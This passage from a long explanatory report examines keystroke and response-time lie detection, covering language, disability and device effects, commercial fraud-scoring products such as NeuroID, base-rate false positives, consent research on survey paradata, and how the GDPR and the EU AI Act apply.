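In *The language of lies* (2018), Suchotzki and Gamer had German speakers lie and tell the truth in German and English. In all three experiments, the difference in response time between lies and truths was smaller in English, mainly because honest answers took longer in English than in German. *The language of lies: a preregistered direct replication of Suchotzki and Gamer* (2019) reports the same pattern among 63 native Dutch speakers. The difference was 308 milliseconds in Dutch and 156 in English, and lies took about as long in either language.

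An analyst who applied a native English speaker's cut-off to Dutch speakers answering in English would flag more of the honest ones. Comparing their suspect answers with their truthful answers in English would avoid that, but liars would be harder to catch because the difference in response time between lies and truthful answers is smaller in a second language. Comparing truthful answers in Dutch with suspect answers in English would be a serious mistake, because the change of language alone would make an honest person look slow.

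It is unclear why lies don't slow down too. Suchotzki and Gamer suggest that a foreign language demands more effort but also feels less emotional, which makes lying easier, and that these two effects cancel out. They found no difference in bodily arousal between the languages, which did not support the emotional part of this explanation. An experiment by Duñabeitia and Costa, described in the Psychonomic Society's *Lying through your dientes is no different from lying through your teeth*, did not support it either, because lying widened Spanish speakers' pupils by a similar amount in Spanish and English.

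The Dutch participants were mostly young and knew English well. Their proficiency had almost no relation to the size of the effect, but the experiment can't show what happens to a migrant who barely understands the form. The replication also cites an earlier comparison of 519 non-native and 95 native speakers that found similar gaps in both groups. Those groups differed in ethnicity as well as language, so the experiments that tested the same people in two languages are better evidence.

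Ordinary surveys show a difference too. In *Correlates of Response Latency on a Web Survey*, Phillips, Kolenikov and colleagues analysed the response times of scientists in Italy, who could answer in Italian or English. Those who chose Italian were faster.

### Autism, movement disorders and other conditions

Suchotzki and colleagues had planned to compare students and other ordinary adults with clinical and forensic groups in their meta-analysis, but they had only four studies of such groups, which was too few. The average delay they report is therefore a poor guide to how illness or disability affects the delay.

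Bagnall, Russell and colleagues (2023), in *Autistic adults' inclination to lie in everyday situations*, compared 41 autistic and 41 non-autistic adults on an online Sheffield test. After adjustment for age, honest answers took 2,358 milliseconds in the autistic group and 2,143 in the non-autistic group, and lying added 244 and 182 milliseconds respectively. Neither difference between the groups was statistically reliable. The study was large enough to detect a moderate difference but could easily have missed a small one.

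The groups did differ reliably in the spread of their honest response times, and a wider spread alone can cause false positives. The published standard errors imply standard deviations of roughly 580 milliseconds for the autistic group and 410 for the non-autistic group. If both groups had the same average, a cut-off that flagged 10% of honest non-autistic people would flag about 18% of honest autistic people. With the observed averages, it would flag about 29%. The two groups reported being about equally inclined to lie.

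Movement disorders affect how people press keys. In *Essential tremor impairs the ability to suppress involuntary action impulses*, 41 people with essential tremor, which makes the hands shake, were slower and less accurate at pressing a key in response to an arrow than 29 people of similar age. *High-accuracy detection of early Parkinson's Disease using multiple characteristics of finger movement* lists longer hold times, slower movement between keys, hesitations and pauses among the signs of the disease that typing can reveal.

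Medical researchers study how people type to look for signs of illness. *Computer keyboard interaction as an indicator of early Parkinson's disease* describes a program that distinguishes patients from healthy people solely by how long they hold down each key. *Diagnostic accuracy of keystroke dynamics as digital biomarkers for fine motor decline* reviews 41 studies of typing in Parkinson's disease, cognitive decline and psychiatric disorders, including one on bipolar disorder that recorded how often people used backspace and autocorrect. An analyst who treats long pauses, irregular rhythm or frequent deletions as signs of deception is using some of the same evidence as these researchers.

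Evidence on lying in these groups is thin. According to *Lies tell the truth about cognitive dysfunction in essential tremor*, people with essential tremor or Parkinson's made more errors than healthy people when told to lie, but not when telling the truth. That result concerns accuracy, so it doesn't show whether lying slows them more than it slows healthy people. It is also unclear how often they lie. *Human moral decision-making through the lens of Parkinson’s disease* describes some studies in which patients were more honest than other people and others in which they were less honest.

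The pooled laboratory studies can't show how often a timing rule would misjudge people with dyslexia, ADHD or anxiety either. Bagnall and colleagues excluded people with any diagnosed or suspected psychiatric or neurocognitive condition other than autism, so their figures don't cover an autistic person who also has ADHD. False positives seem likely, because a person with dyslexia may need longer to read the question and may correct more spellings, a person with ADHD may break off halfway through, and an anxious person may reword a truthful answer several times. Measuring these effects would require experiments that give the same lie test to people with and without each condition.

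Some clinicians already worry about this. *Ethics and Fairness Considerations in AI-Based Deception Detection Technologies* (King, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) reports on focus groups with 18 therapists, who were also in therapy themselves, about an imagined AI system that looks for deception during sessions. Half of the therapists brought up clients' existing conditions, and some feared that false positives would damage trust. Their professional opinions carry weight but don't measure error rates.

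### Schooling, typing practice and culture

Someone who seldom types may search for each letter, leaving long gaps in the log whether or not the answer is true. Andreadis observed that less educated people generally take longer over surveys, so a fixed cut-off would probably flag more of them. Neither point shows how much lying slows such people down. The Padua typing experiments relied on students and other highly educated people, and the Italian survey covered only scientists. Even among the scientists, Phillips and colleagues found that senior staff took 12.8 seconds over a typical question and junior staff 11.2. Age may explain the difference, but they had no data on it.

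The copying task that Banerjee and colleagues used in their study of fake reviews would adjust for slow typing but not for slow spelling or composing, because copying a text requires neither spelling nor composing.

Research on culture mostly concerns speech. *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech* points out that most studies of how liars speak have tested English speakers, and that normal pauses vary between languages. For example, Russian speakers pause for longer than English speakers in informal monologues, so a pause limit set on English speakers could flag honest Russian speakers. In the paper's experiment, 19 native Italian speakers took longer to begin an answer when they were lying. Liars may therefore hesitate in many languages, even though normal pause lengths differ.

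The typing experiments in Italy, South Korea and the United States don't show whether false-positive rates for written answers differ between countries, because each used a different task. To find out, a researcher would have to run the same task in several countries and publish the false-positive rate for each. Duolingo's figures allow this comparison for copied essays.

### Phones and assistive software

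Bagnall and colleagues excluded people who used phones, as did the Padua researchers in their online test. Their results therefore don't show how well the methods work on phones, which many customers and job applicants would use. Predictive text can enter a whole word after one tap, which leaves no hold times or gaps for the individual letters.

Blind people who use a screen reader take longer to press the first key because they have to listen to the page. In the museum experiment, young adults took 3.1 seconds on average from the start of a spoken question to a truthful yes or no, even for questions as easy as whether grass is green. A company that calibrated its form on people who read silently could mistake the time spent listening for hesitation.

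A slow connection lengthens any response time the server measures. Measuring the time with a script in the browser avoids this, but the script may start timing before the whole question has loaded.

Home use can also reduce accuracy. *Screening of Parkinsonian subtle fine-motor impairment from touchscreen typing via deep learning* cites a Parkinson's test, based on key hold times, that had an area under the curve of 0.83 when people typed in a clinic and 0.76 when they typed at home. *Systematic Review Looking at the Use of Technology* reports that the test correctly identified only 69% of healthy people as healthy when used at home. A lie detector developed in a laboratory could similarly lose accuracy outside it.

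### Comparing people with themselves

The standard remedy is to compare each person's suspect answers with their own truthful ones. The museum data allow a rough test of this. Debey and colleagues published how consistent each group's lie–truth gap was between odd and even trials. That consistency indicates how far two sets of 60 truthful answers from one person would differ by chance. Suppose the analyst flags people whose suspect answers average more than 131 milliseconds slower than their truthful ones.

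| Age | Honest people flagged, single cut-off | Honest people flagged, own baseline | Liars flagged, own baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–8 | 72% | 19% | 51% |
| 18–29 | 10% | 10% | 53% |
| 60–77 | 53% | 11% | 84% |

Using a personal baseline almost removes the disadvantage for honest people over 60. It also catches twice as many lying young adults as the single cut-off did. Young children are still falsely flagged more often because their response times are less consistent. Older liars are far more likely to be caught than younger ones because lying slows them more.

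These figures depend on conditions that a company could rarely meet. The truthful and suspect answers came from the same questions, in the same session, on the same laptop. If people gave their truthful answers on the fastest browser set-up in the plunger tests and their suspect ones on the slowest, the extra 83 milliseconds would raise the share of honest young adults who are flagged from 10% to about 32%.

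Differences between the questions are harder to correct for. The Dutch participants in the language experiment took longer over emotional questions, such as whether they had ever lost someone they loved, than over neutral ones, such as whether they had an aquarium. Phillips and colleagues estimated that a factual question took 12.8 seconds and a comparable opinion question took 19.5 seconds. An analyst can correct for a question that slows everyone equally, but not for one that is painful only to the person answering it. A question about theft may upset an applicant whom a previous employer falsely accused, and the applicant's answers about hobbies or addresses would not reveal that.

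Suchotzki and colleagues give an example from a police test based on vocal stress. In 2012 George Zimmerman, a neighbourhood watch coordinator, shot and killed the teenager Trayvon Martin and said he had acted in self-defence. The test compared his voice when he answered whether he had feared for his life with his voice when he answered whether he had ever broken the speed limit. The examiners concluded that he was telling the truth. Timing his answers instead would still have meant comparing a question about a killing with one about speeding, even though both sets of answers were his own.

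Lying can slow answers more on some topics than on others, and this pattern can differ between people. *Sex, Lies and fMRI* reports that men and women answered equally fast overall, but that lying slowed men more on personal questions than on general ones, a difference women did not show. An analyst who used general questions to measure how much lying slows a man could therefore misjudge his answers about himself.

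A baseline also goes out of date. *Psychomotor Impairment Detection via Finger Interactions with a Computer Keyboard* (Giancardo, Sánchez-Ferro and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that used how long keys were held down to detect when 14 healthy people were still groggy from sleep, with an area under the curve above 0.9. The typing of someone with Parkinson's changes as they tire during the day and as the disease progresses. The scientists in Italy answered most slowly in mid-afternoon and around midnight. They also slowed down over the first 10 to 15 minutes of the survey and then sped up, so questions at the start would make a poor baseline for questions half an hour later.

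Differences in people's usual speed explained less than half of the variation in that survey's response times. After Phillips and colleagues adjusted for everything they measured, consistent differences between people accounted for 21.5% of the remaining variation and differences between questions for 17.5%. Subtracting each person's usual speed would narrow the spread of response times by only about 11% on the logarithmic scale the researchers used. If an analyst also removed the differences between questions, about one answer in six would still take more than 1.6 times as long as expected.

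Free typing also makes it hard to collect enough comparable material. *An Investigation into Keystroke Dynamics and Heart Rate Variability* (Unni, Gowda and Smeaton, 2021) recorded two people at work and compared how fast each typed the ten most common English letter pairs with that person's own averages. One of them typed none of the ten pairs in 56% of the five-minute periods. Such gaps would affect anyone who types in short bursts. Differences from the averages had little relation to a heart-rate measure of stress, though two people are far too few to rule out a connection.

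The number of suspect answers matters most. The next table uses the same museum data for young adults and assumes 60 truthful answers for comparison. In each row, the analyst sets the limit to flag 10% of honest people.

| Suspect answers | Liars flagged |
|---|---|
| 60 | 53% |
| 20 | 42% |
| 5 | 27% |
| 1 | 16% |

Collecting additional truthful answers would barely improve the result in the last row, because the uncertainty comes from the single suspect answer. The employer who asks about theft only once has the same problem. If 50 of 1,000 applicants lied, and the form worked as well as the museum test, the employer would flag 8 of the liars and 95 honest applicants.

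## Companies that watch how customers fill in forms

A bank has no typing history for someone applying for a first account and may see that person fill in only one form. Even so, several companies sell software that scores how new customers type. Two professors who study lying and typing founded one of these companies, NeuroID, in 2015, and the credit bureau Experian bought it in 2024.

### From keystrokes to a risk score

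The bank adds the vendor's script to its application page. In BYU News, Wilson describes a script that runs in the background of the browser, records how and when the customer types, and sends the timings to a server. FICO's *Account Opening*, which presents NeuroID's product to lenders, lists typing speed, mouse movements, taps, swipes, and device and network information. According to the University of Arizona's *U of A fraud detection startup NeuroID acquired by Experian* (2024), the software first determines whether the user is a person or a bot, then whether a person is "genuine or risky". It does this by estimating how familiar people are with the details they enter.

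A man applying for a loan in his own name might type his name and date of birth quickly, pause before his postcode because he moved last month, and correct a digit in his phone number. A program that looks for signs that applicants don't know the details they are entering could raise his risk score for both the pause and the correction. The lender decides how to respond to a high score, for example by asking for an identity document, while applicants with low scores go straight through.

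Companies use typing data for at least four purposes, and each requires a different comparison.

| Purpose | What the software compares | Honest customer it could misjudge |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a returning user | The person's earlier typing | Someone with an injured hand |
| Detecting a bot | How people normally type and move | Someone whose browser fills in the form |
| Detecting a thief who opens a new account | How people type familiar details | Someone applying on behalf of a parent |
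| Judging whether an answer is sincere | The person's other answers, or other people's answers to the same question | Someone who finds the question upsetting |

The Fraud Practice draws a similar line between vendors that identify returning users and vendors that look for stress and other signs of deceit. The difference matters when a lender assesses the evidence. In Fortune (2017), Experian and its partner recommended behavioural data mainly for catching bots that apply for credit with stolen identities. A bot that fills in ten fields in a second is easy to tell from a person, but catching it is not evidence that the software can tell an honest customer from one who is lying about a previous insurance claim.

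### How lie detection became fraud detection

NeuroID's founders, Joseph Valacich and Jeffrey Jenkins, met at the University of Arizona in 2011. Valacich told the university's business school, Eller College of Management (2021), that they first used mouse movements to identify frustrated online shoppers, and then realised that mouse movements and typing might also help them assess a person's credibility.

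The link to the academic research is direct. Jenkins worked on the chatbot experiment in which students' lies took about 10% longer to type, and he and Valacich, with Grimes, proposed the model of disturbed typing rhythm. They applied for a patent in 2013, and the US patent office granted it seven years later.

The patent *Identifying deceptive answers to online questions through human-computer interaction data* (Valacich and Jenkins, 2020) describes something close to a polygraph for web forms. The system records the speed, idle time and changes of direction of the cursor as a person moves it towards an answer, and can also record typing. It compares these measurements with the same person's behaviour on harmless questions, or with other people's average behaviour on the same question. The result indicates whether the answer is truthful or deceptive, and if it is unclear, the system can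 ask a follow-up question.

The inventors write that the system can detect deception, concealment or a heightened emotional response. Honest people can also have a heightened emotional response, so a system that reacts to all three can't identify lies. The patent doesn't establish how well the method works, because an examiner decides whether an invention is new and doesn't measure its error rate.

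The company's early product, Neuro-Screen, gave each user a "suspicion index score". The local news site This Is Tucson reported that it used more than 250 measures and compared a person's answers with their answers to control questions, such as date of birth and gender, and with the behaviour of over 7,000 people who had tested it. If someone hovered over an answer for too long, the software might flag that question. The company suggested using it to find insurance claims that needed a closer look and job applicants who lied about their qualifications.

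Valacich told the site that no technology can establish that someone is a liar. That is a sensible limit, but a list of answers that "may not be truthful" gives an insurer much the same judgement in softer words.

More recent descriptions of this monitoring emphasize whether customers seem familiar with the personal details they enter. That inference is better supported but applies to fewer kinds of deception, since a borrower who exaggerates his income can still type his own name and address fluently.

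Experian began offering NeuroID's analysis through its fraud-prevention service in December 2023, as Biometric Update reports, and bought the company in August 2024. Another credit bureau, TransUnion, has built NeuroID's analysis into one of its products.

### What the 95.5% figure covers

The reported accuracy of 95.5% comes from *Are You, You?*, the study of new users' typing by Valacich, Jenkins, Wilson and others. According to BYU News, participants typed their own names, email addresses and other details as well as other people's, so "fraud" meant typing someone else's details in an experiment. The study split about 1,000 participants across four experiments, and the researchers gradually improved the system over the course of them.

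A real thief might practise the stolen details, paste them in, or have a bot type them. Honest customers also differ from the participants, because some fill in forms for a spouse or have just changed their phone number. The figure is for the experimental system, and Experian's product could do better or worse.

Several of the researchers also had a stake in the technology. Two of them founded NeuroID, and Wilson was its director of data science from 2018 to 2022, according to his CV at BYU's Marriott business school. A test by a lender or an independent laboratory would carry more weight, though these ties are no reason to dismiss a paper in a respected journal.

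BYU News gives only this overall figure. The next table shows what would happen with 100,000 applications if the figure held for both fraudulent and honest ones.

| Fraudulent applications | Fraudulent ones flagged | Honest ones flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (5%) | 4,775 | 4,275 | 53% |
| 1,000 (1%) | 955 | 4,455 | 18% |
| 100 (0.1%) | 96 | 4,496 | 2% |

The base rate of fraud can also change suddenly. If a gang submits thousands of applications at once, most flags may be correct. FICO's page describes a "Fraud Ring Indicator" that monitors the behaviour of all applicants for such shifts, which is much easier than judging one hesitant customer.

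### Fewer checks for most, an unseen score for all

The companies' best argument for this monitoring is that the alternatives are worse. Lenders often verify identity by asking about a person's past, such as a former address. After the 2017 data breach at the credit bureau Equifax exposed the details of 147 million people, thieves could look up many of the answers. *Are You, You?*, by David Kim and co-authors, reports that fraudsters pass these checks 92% of the time and genuine customers only 46%.

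Typing analysis lets a lender reserve extra checks for a minority of applicants. At a base rate of 1%, the system in the table would let about 94,600 of the 100,000 applicants through without further questions, and only 45 of those would be fraudsters. TransUnion estimates that companies worldwide lose more than $100 billion in sales by wrongly stopping good customers. TransUnion has a product to sell, so its estimate may be too high, but honest customers do abandon forms when they are asked for too much.

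The harm from a false positive depends on what the lender does next. Wilson suggests flagging perhaps the most suspicious 10% of applications and verifying those applicants' identity. If 1,000 of 100,000 applicants were fraudsters, 9,000 of the 10,000 people flagged would be honest even if the typing analysis caught every fraudster. Checking an identity document would clear most of the honest people in a few minutes. But if the lender instead quizzed the flagged applicants about their past, and they passed at the rates Kim and his co-authors reported, it would turn away 4,860 honest people and only 80 fraudsters.

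Refusing flagged customers outright would also hide the system's mistakes, because a lender that rejects a genuine customer never learns of the error and may record the rejection as fraud prevented. Asking flagged customers for a document instead lets the lender find out which flags were wrong.

The customer is in a weak position to object. FICO's page lists "Invisible Customer Protection" among the product's features, and a customer who doesn't know about the score can't explain that she was typing her mother's details with her mother beside her. She also has no document to prove why she paused for nine seconds, as she would have if she needed to correct a wrong address in her credit file and could send in a utility bill.

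Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that disabled people and inexperienced computer users could be wrongly flagged, and told This Is Tucson that a person should look into every case. Human review works only if the reviewer has other evidence to consult. Even with video, Duolingo's proctors rejected only half of the fake copying alerts under their original guidelines.

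### Text that people typed but never sent

Websites can collect the answers a loan applicant means to send, and also words that a person types and then deletes or never submits.

Sauvik Das, a doctoral student interning at Facebook, and Adam Kramer, a data scientist there, studied abandoned posts in *Self-Censorship on Facebook* (2013). They followed 3.9 million users for 17 days. They counted a post or comment as censored if someone typed at least five characters and didn't share it within ten minutes. By this measure, 71% of users censored themselves at least once. Facebook's servers received only a yes-or-no signal that someone had entered text, not the text itself.

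People held back posts more often than comments, and held back status updates and group posts most of all. Das and Kramer see this as evidence that people censor themselves because of who they think will read a post. Men abandoned more posts than women, but not more comments.

These are patterns across millions of people, but a single abandoned post is far more ambiguous. In *Self-Censorship on Facebook (Paper)*, a web forum discussion, a reader notes that someone may leave a post open for ten minutes because they got distracted, had to look up a fact, or were writing a long text. The study counted such posts as censored even if the person published them later. Das and Kramer defended this by calling the posts temporarily censored, but that term implies a motive that the data don't show.

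Other websites do collect the text. *Leaky Forms* (Senol, Acar and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2021 test in which an automated browser visited the 100,000 most popular websites. The browser typed email addresses and passwords into forms without submitting them and recorded where the data went. Visits from the European Union and the United States gave different results. Munir and colleagues later ran their 15,000-site test from California, filling in more than 300,000 forms. The table shows how many sites sent typed data to outside companies before submission.

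| Test | Data sent | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Senol and colleagues, from the EU | Email address | 1,844 (1.8%) |
| Senol and colleagues, from the US | Email address | 2,950 (3.0%) |
| Munir and colleagues, from California | Email address | 1.09% |
| Munir and colleagues, from California | Text typed into form fields | 2.09% |

The lower figure for email addresses in the later test doesn't show that websites have improved, because Munir and colleagues counted only scripts that listened for individual key presses, and they included many less popular sites. They also found that some companies used the unsubmitted addresses to send marketing emails.

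Senol and colleagues also found outside session-replay scripts collecting passwords on 52 websites. These scripts record a visit so that the site's owner can play it back. The websites fixed the problem after the researchers reported it, according to Fortune (2022).

Neither team found websites using unsent text to judge anyone's honesty, but a company can use the same recording for several purposes. Marriott, one of the companies on the *Leaky Forms* list, told The Register (2022) that the information its analytics supplier collected helped with customer care, technical support and fraud prevention.

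Trackers from large advertising companies can collect form data too, if the website's owner allows it. *Tracker Installations Are Not Created Equal* (Kieserman, Andreou and colleagues, 2025) examined the settings on 40,150 websites. Owners had switched on form collection in 62.3% of Meta's trackers but 11.6% of Google's, perhaps because Meta offers the option during basic setup. Among finance websites with Meta's tracker, the share was 20.3%.

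Both companies say that hashing, which scrambles the data into a code, protects privacy. Kieserman and colleagues call this misleading, because the same email address always produces the same code, so Meta can still match it to an existing profile. Their figures show how owners configured the trackers, but not how often a tracker sent data before a visitor pressed submit. In the *Leaky Forms* study, though, Facebook's tracker sent a hashed email address on 17 websites where the browser had not clicked a submit button.

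### Monitoring moods at work

Employers could apply similar methods to their staff. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) cites patent records as evidence that companies including Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta are interested in data on how people feel at work. Companies patent many ideas that they never build, so these records don't show how many employers monitor workers' emotions.

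Valacich and Jenkins's patent also describes an online survey that an organisation could send to all its employees at once to find "insider threats", such as people who might steal secrets or sabotage its network. The system would alert someone in the organisation to abnormal behaviour so that it could be investigated further. NeuroID's fraud product is in commercial use, but the patent doesn't show that any employer has used the survey.

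The inventors compare the search to finding a needle in a haystack, and the rarity of real threats is also the main difficulty with their solution. If ten people in a company of 10,000 were real threats, a survey with the 95.5% accuracy reported for detecting identity fraud would flag nearly all ten, along with about 450 innocent colleagues.

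## Consent to recording, and what the law forbids

An employee who fills in such a survey agrees to answer its questions but may not know that software is also timing the answers. Survey researchers who record paradata have the same problem, and several have tested how respondents react when they find out.

### What people agree to

In *Informed Consent for Web Paradata Use*, Couper and Singer (2013) asked members of three online panels whether they would take part in imaginary surveys. Some descriptions of the surveys didn't mention recording, while others said the researchers would also collect keystrokes and time stamps. People who were willing to take such a survey then said whether the researchers could use these data.

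In *Privacy Attitudes toward Mouse-Tracking Paradata Collection*, Henninger, Kieslich and colleagues adapted the experiment to mouse movements. One group of Germans had to accept or refuse the survey and the tracking together, while the other decided about the survey first and the tracking afterwards.

| Experiment | Would take part, recording not mentioned | Would take part, recording mentioned | Would take part and allow use of the data |
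|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2008 | 65% | 58% | 38% |
| United States, 2009 | 73% | 64% | 54% |
| United States, volunteer panel | 79% | 68% | 57% |
| Germany, 2019, one decision | – | 75% | 75% |
| Germany, 2019, two decisions | 86% | – | 62% |

Mentioning the recording reduced participation by up to 11 percentage points. The form of the request also mattered in the German results, where 13% more of the sample accepted tracking when it was bundled with the survey than when they could refuse it separately. Bundling gives researchers more tracking data, but some of those people presumably put up with tracking for the sake of the survey.

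Couper and Singer found no wording that reliably made people more willing to be recorded. In the Dutch experiment, the shortest notice listed "keystrokes, time stamps, and characteristics of your browser". A longer one added that these data show whether people change their answers and how long they take. With the shortest notice, 56% were willing, compared with 57% with the longer one. In the 2009 experiment, 70% accepted recording that would help researchers understand their answers, and 62% accepted recording that would improve the questionnaire. In the third experiment, 65% accepted the first purpose and 70% the second. Henninger and colleagues found that giving a reason did not make people more willing, and it made those deciding about the tracking separately slightly less willing.

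Many people misunderstood the request. Some Dutch participants feared that somebody would tamper with their browser after the survey. People shown the American notices gave tracking as a reason for refusing, even though the notices stated, "We never track your browsing behavior". Some of those who agreed may have misunderstood the request too.

People's answers about imaginary surveys may not reliably predict their real decisions. The best evidence comes from the third experiment, where Couper and Singer asked a group who had just finished an actual survey for permission to use data already recorded. Of that group, 31% refused, though the survey had asked about privacy, which may have made them more cautious.

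A plain definition of the data being recorded can make people more favourable to its use. Kunz and Gummer (2020), in *Understanding Respondents' Attitudes Toward Web Paradata Use*, asked about 2,200 Germans for their opinion of three kinds of data. When people were asked only about time stamps for mouse clicks, 65% approved of their use. This rose to 75% when they were told that the time stamps show how long each answer takes, and fewer people had no opinion. Mentioning a benefit to researchers or respondents as well brought no further improvement.

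Kunz and Gummer then used response times to check whether people had read the explanations. People who saw only the question averaged 32 seconds on the page, while those who saw the longest versions averaged 38 to 41. This is a modest inference about whether groups had read a text, not about whether anyone was honest.

### Permission to record and permission to judge

Kunz and Gummer asked people to allow use for scientific purposes only, and the stated purpose in the other notices was to understand answers or improve questionnaires. Nobody was asked to let a researcher judge from their pauses whether they were lying, so the approval rates can't show that most people accept honesty scoring.

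Couper and Singer say the problem arises when researchers treat information about the answering process as information about the person who answered. They cite Heerwegh, who developed an early script for recording what respondents do on a page. He warned researchers not to use it to "spy" on respondents, and never to replace a person's final answer with something from the recording. Restoring the job applicant's deleted "Only once" as the true answer would break the second rule.

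*Informing about Web Paradata Collection and Use* (Kunz, Beuthner and colleagues, 2020), from the German social science institute GESIS, includes a model notice for researchers. The notice lists the data and the purposes, and includes a promise to analyse the data "without drawing conclusions about your person". This may mean only that nobody will try to identify the respondent. But a respondent could reasonably take it to rule out judgements about their character, so a researcher who gave this notice and then flagged slow respondents as liars would mislead them.

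Even ordinary survey research comes close to this line. Kunz and Hadler describe using recordings to classify respondents as multitaskers or people who make little effort. These labels are less damaging than "liar", but they are still conclusions about people who may have agreed only to technical data collection.

### When the notice changes the behaviour

Kunz and Hadler say that one advantage of paradata is that people behave naturally, because the recording doesn't intrude. Telling people about the recording could remove that advantage. They can write a draft elsewhere if they know that software saves deleted words, or answer quickly if they know that it scores pauses.

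Kunz, Beuthner and colleagues summarise four studies in which general notices about recording had almost no significant effects on response behaviour, including response times and skipped questions. But a job applicant facing an honesty score has a much stronger reason to disguise hesitation than someone answering an ordinary survey for a researcher who wants to improve the questionnaire. In the laboratory, the extra time people took to lie largely disappeared when they learned how the tests worked.

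Employers face a conflict between informing applicants and protecting the measurement, which survey researchers can mostly avoid. If a notice is specific enough for applicants to understand what will be inferred from their timing and edits, dishonest applicants can learn from it what to control. It may also make honest applicants nervous, which may cause them to hesitate. A vague notice avoids these problems, but an applicant who accepts it has agreed to little more than being recorded.

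Selective refusal would distort the results too. If 31% of applicants declined, the employer would have no scores for them. The employer could treat refusal as suspicious instead, but then refusing would no longer be a free choice.

### What the professional codes require

Professional bodies disagree about when a notice is enough. The table combines their guidance, as described by Couper and Singer; Kunz and Gummer; Kunz, Beuthner and colleagues; and Henninger and colleagues.

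| Guidance | What researchers should do |
|---|---|
| CASRO, American survey companies (2011) | Obtain consent before using keystroke loggers |
| ESOMAR, international market research body (2011) | State clearly what the survey captures; never use spyware |
| American public opinion researchers' association, AAPOR (2010) | Describe the study well enough for a free, informed decision |
| Four German associations (2007) | Ask first if the survey will imperceptibly collect extra data |
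| GESIS (2020) | Inform people; obtain consent if the data are personal, unless a research exception applies |
| German Society for Online Research (2021) | Obtain active consent, particularly when linking recordings to answers; a notice may do for quality control |

Couper and Singer note that the CASRO and ESOMAR codes did not address paradata directly. An ordinary keystroke logger captures everything a person types on a computer, while a survey script works only on the survey's page. Researchers could reasonably disagree about whether the rule for keystroke loggers also covers survey scripts.

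GESIS, a German research institute, lists keyboard inputs, mouse movements and time stamps among data that are usually non-personal, for which the law does not require explicit consent. It also warns that combining such data with survey answers can make someone identifiable. An honesty score needs that combination, because the analyst has to know which answer the person hesitated over. A job application also includes the person's name, so an employer can't rely on the rule for anonymous surveys.

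### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, covers personal data, defined as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. An applicant's response latency is personal data once the employer stores it with the application, and so is any conclusion drawn from it. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data because they assessed the candidate. An honesty score is also an assessment of a person, so it is personal data even if it is wrong.

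The applicant can therefore ask for a copy of the score but would have no document to disprove it. A bank customer flagged for pausing would have the same problem.

Under the GDPR, consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". Employers will have trouble meeting these conditions. An applicant who expects to be rejected for refusing does not consent freely. A consent box that mentions "technical data" does not specifically cover judging honesty, and an applicant who has never heard that honesty can be inferred from such data is not informed.

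But consent is only one of six legal grounds, and an employer would more plausibly claim a legitimate interest in preventing theft. The employer would then have to show that the scoring is necessary and that the applicant's interests don't outweigh its own. Scoring a single answer would miss most liars and flag far more honest applicants than dishonest ones, based on the figures from the museum experiment, so the employer would find it hard to argue that the scoring is necessary.

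The GDPR also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they significantly affect someone. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice applied this rule to a German credit agency that calculated scores for lenders. It held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. The rule could also affect an employer whose recruiter routinely rejected everyone a vendor's software scored as dishonest, even though the recruiter formally made each decision.

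### Is a lie an emotion?

The EU's AI Act goes further than data protection law by banning some inferences outright. Article 5(1)(f) prohibits AI systems that infer a person's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

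The AI Act's ban mentions only emotions, but the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system, in Article 3(39), covers systems that use biometric data to infer "emotions or intentions". In its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, the European Commission reads the two provisions together and concludes that the ban includes inferences about intentions but applies only to inferences based on biometric data. The law firm Freshfields also notes the extension to intentions.

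The Commission treats the way a person types as biometric data. On its reading, the ban covers a system that infers emotions from keystrokes, but not one that infers them from the wording of a text.

This divides the traces in the applicant's log. Hold times and gaps between keys describe a way of typing. The deleted words "Only once" are text, so a program that judged only those words would probably fall outside the ban, however intrusive it was. Response latency is harder to classify. A pause before the first key press is part of how someone types, but the time until a server receives a completed page reveals little about the person's movements. The guidelines do not cover that case.

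Recital 18 of the Act lists emotions including anger, embarrassment and shame, but not deception. An employer could therefore argue that a lie detector is not an emotion detector, but there are three reasons to doubt that this argument would succeed.

Lying requires an intent to deceive, so a system that labels an answer a lie rather than a mistake infers an intention. Many lie-detection methods also rely on stress or arousal, and a system that infers stress infers something close to an emotion. The Commission mentions lie detectors when it lists police uses of emotion recognition. It also asks for a broad reading of "emotions or intentions" and warns companies not to evade the ban by calling an emotion an attitude.

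There is a reasonable argument that some detectors fall outside the Act's ban on inferring emotions. A program might report only that an answer is likely to be inaccurate, or that a question took mental effort, without identifying the cause. The Commission allows universities to track students' eyes for signs that they are consulting forbidden material, because detecting what someone looks at does not reveal an emotion. By the same reasoning, the ban probably doesn't cover a detector that distinguishes copying from composing. The Act also lists police polygraphs separately from emotion recognition systems, which suggests that its drafters did not treat the two as identical.

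A score for general dishonesty is the hardest case to classify, because dishonesty is a latent trait rather than an emotion or an intention. But if the software produces that score by first judging particular answers to be lies, it has inferred intentions. The better reading is that the law prohibits AI systems that score keystrokes at work for lying. This reading isn't settled, because the guidelines don't bind the courts and the Court of Justice would make the final decision.

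### Who falls outside the European ban

Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* stresses that the Act prohibits only some uses of emotion recognition. The Commission's examples show that whether a use is prohibited depends heavily on the setting.

| Use of an AI system | The Commission's position |
|---|---|
| Inferring job candidates' emotions during recruitment | Banned |
| Inferring call-centre workers' anger from their voices | Banned, with a narrow allowance for private training |
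| Inferring callers' anger from their voices | Not banned by this rule |
| Inferring customers' emotions from keystrokes to choose advertisements | Not banned by this rule |
| Inferring applicants' emotions in a university admissions test | Banned |
| Using cameras to spot a customer about to rob a bank | Not banned by this rule if staff are not tracked and safeguards exist |

The Commission permits the last example because the cameras monitor customers, not because planning a robbery falls outside the category of emotions and intentions.

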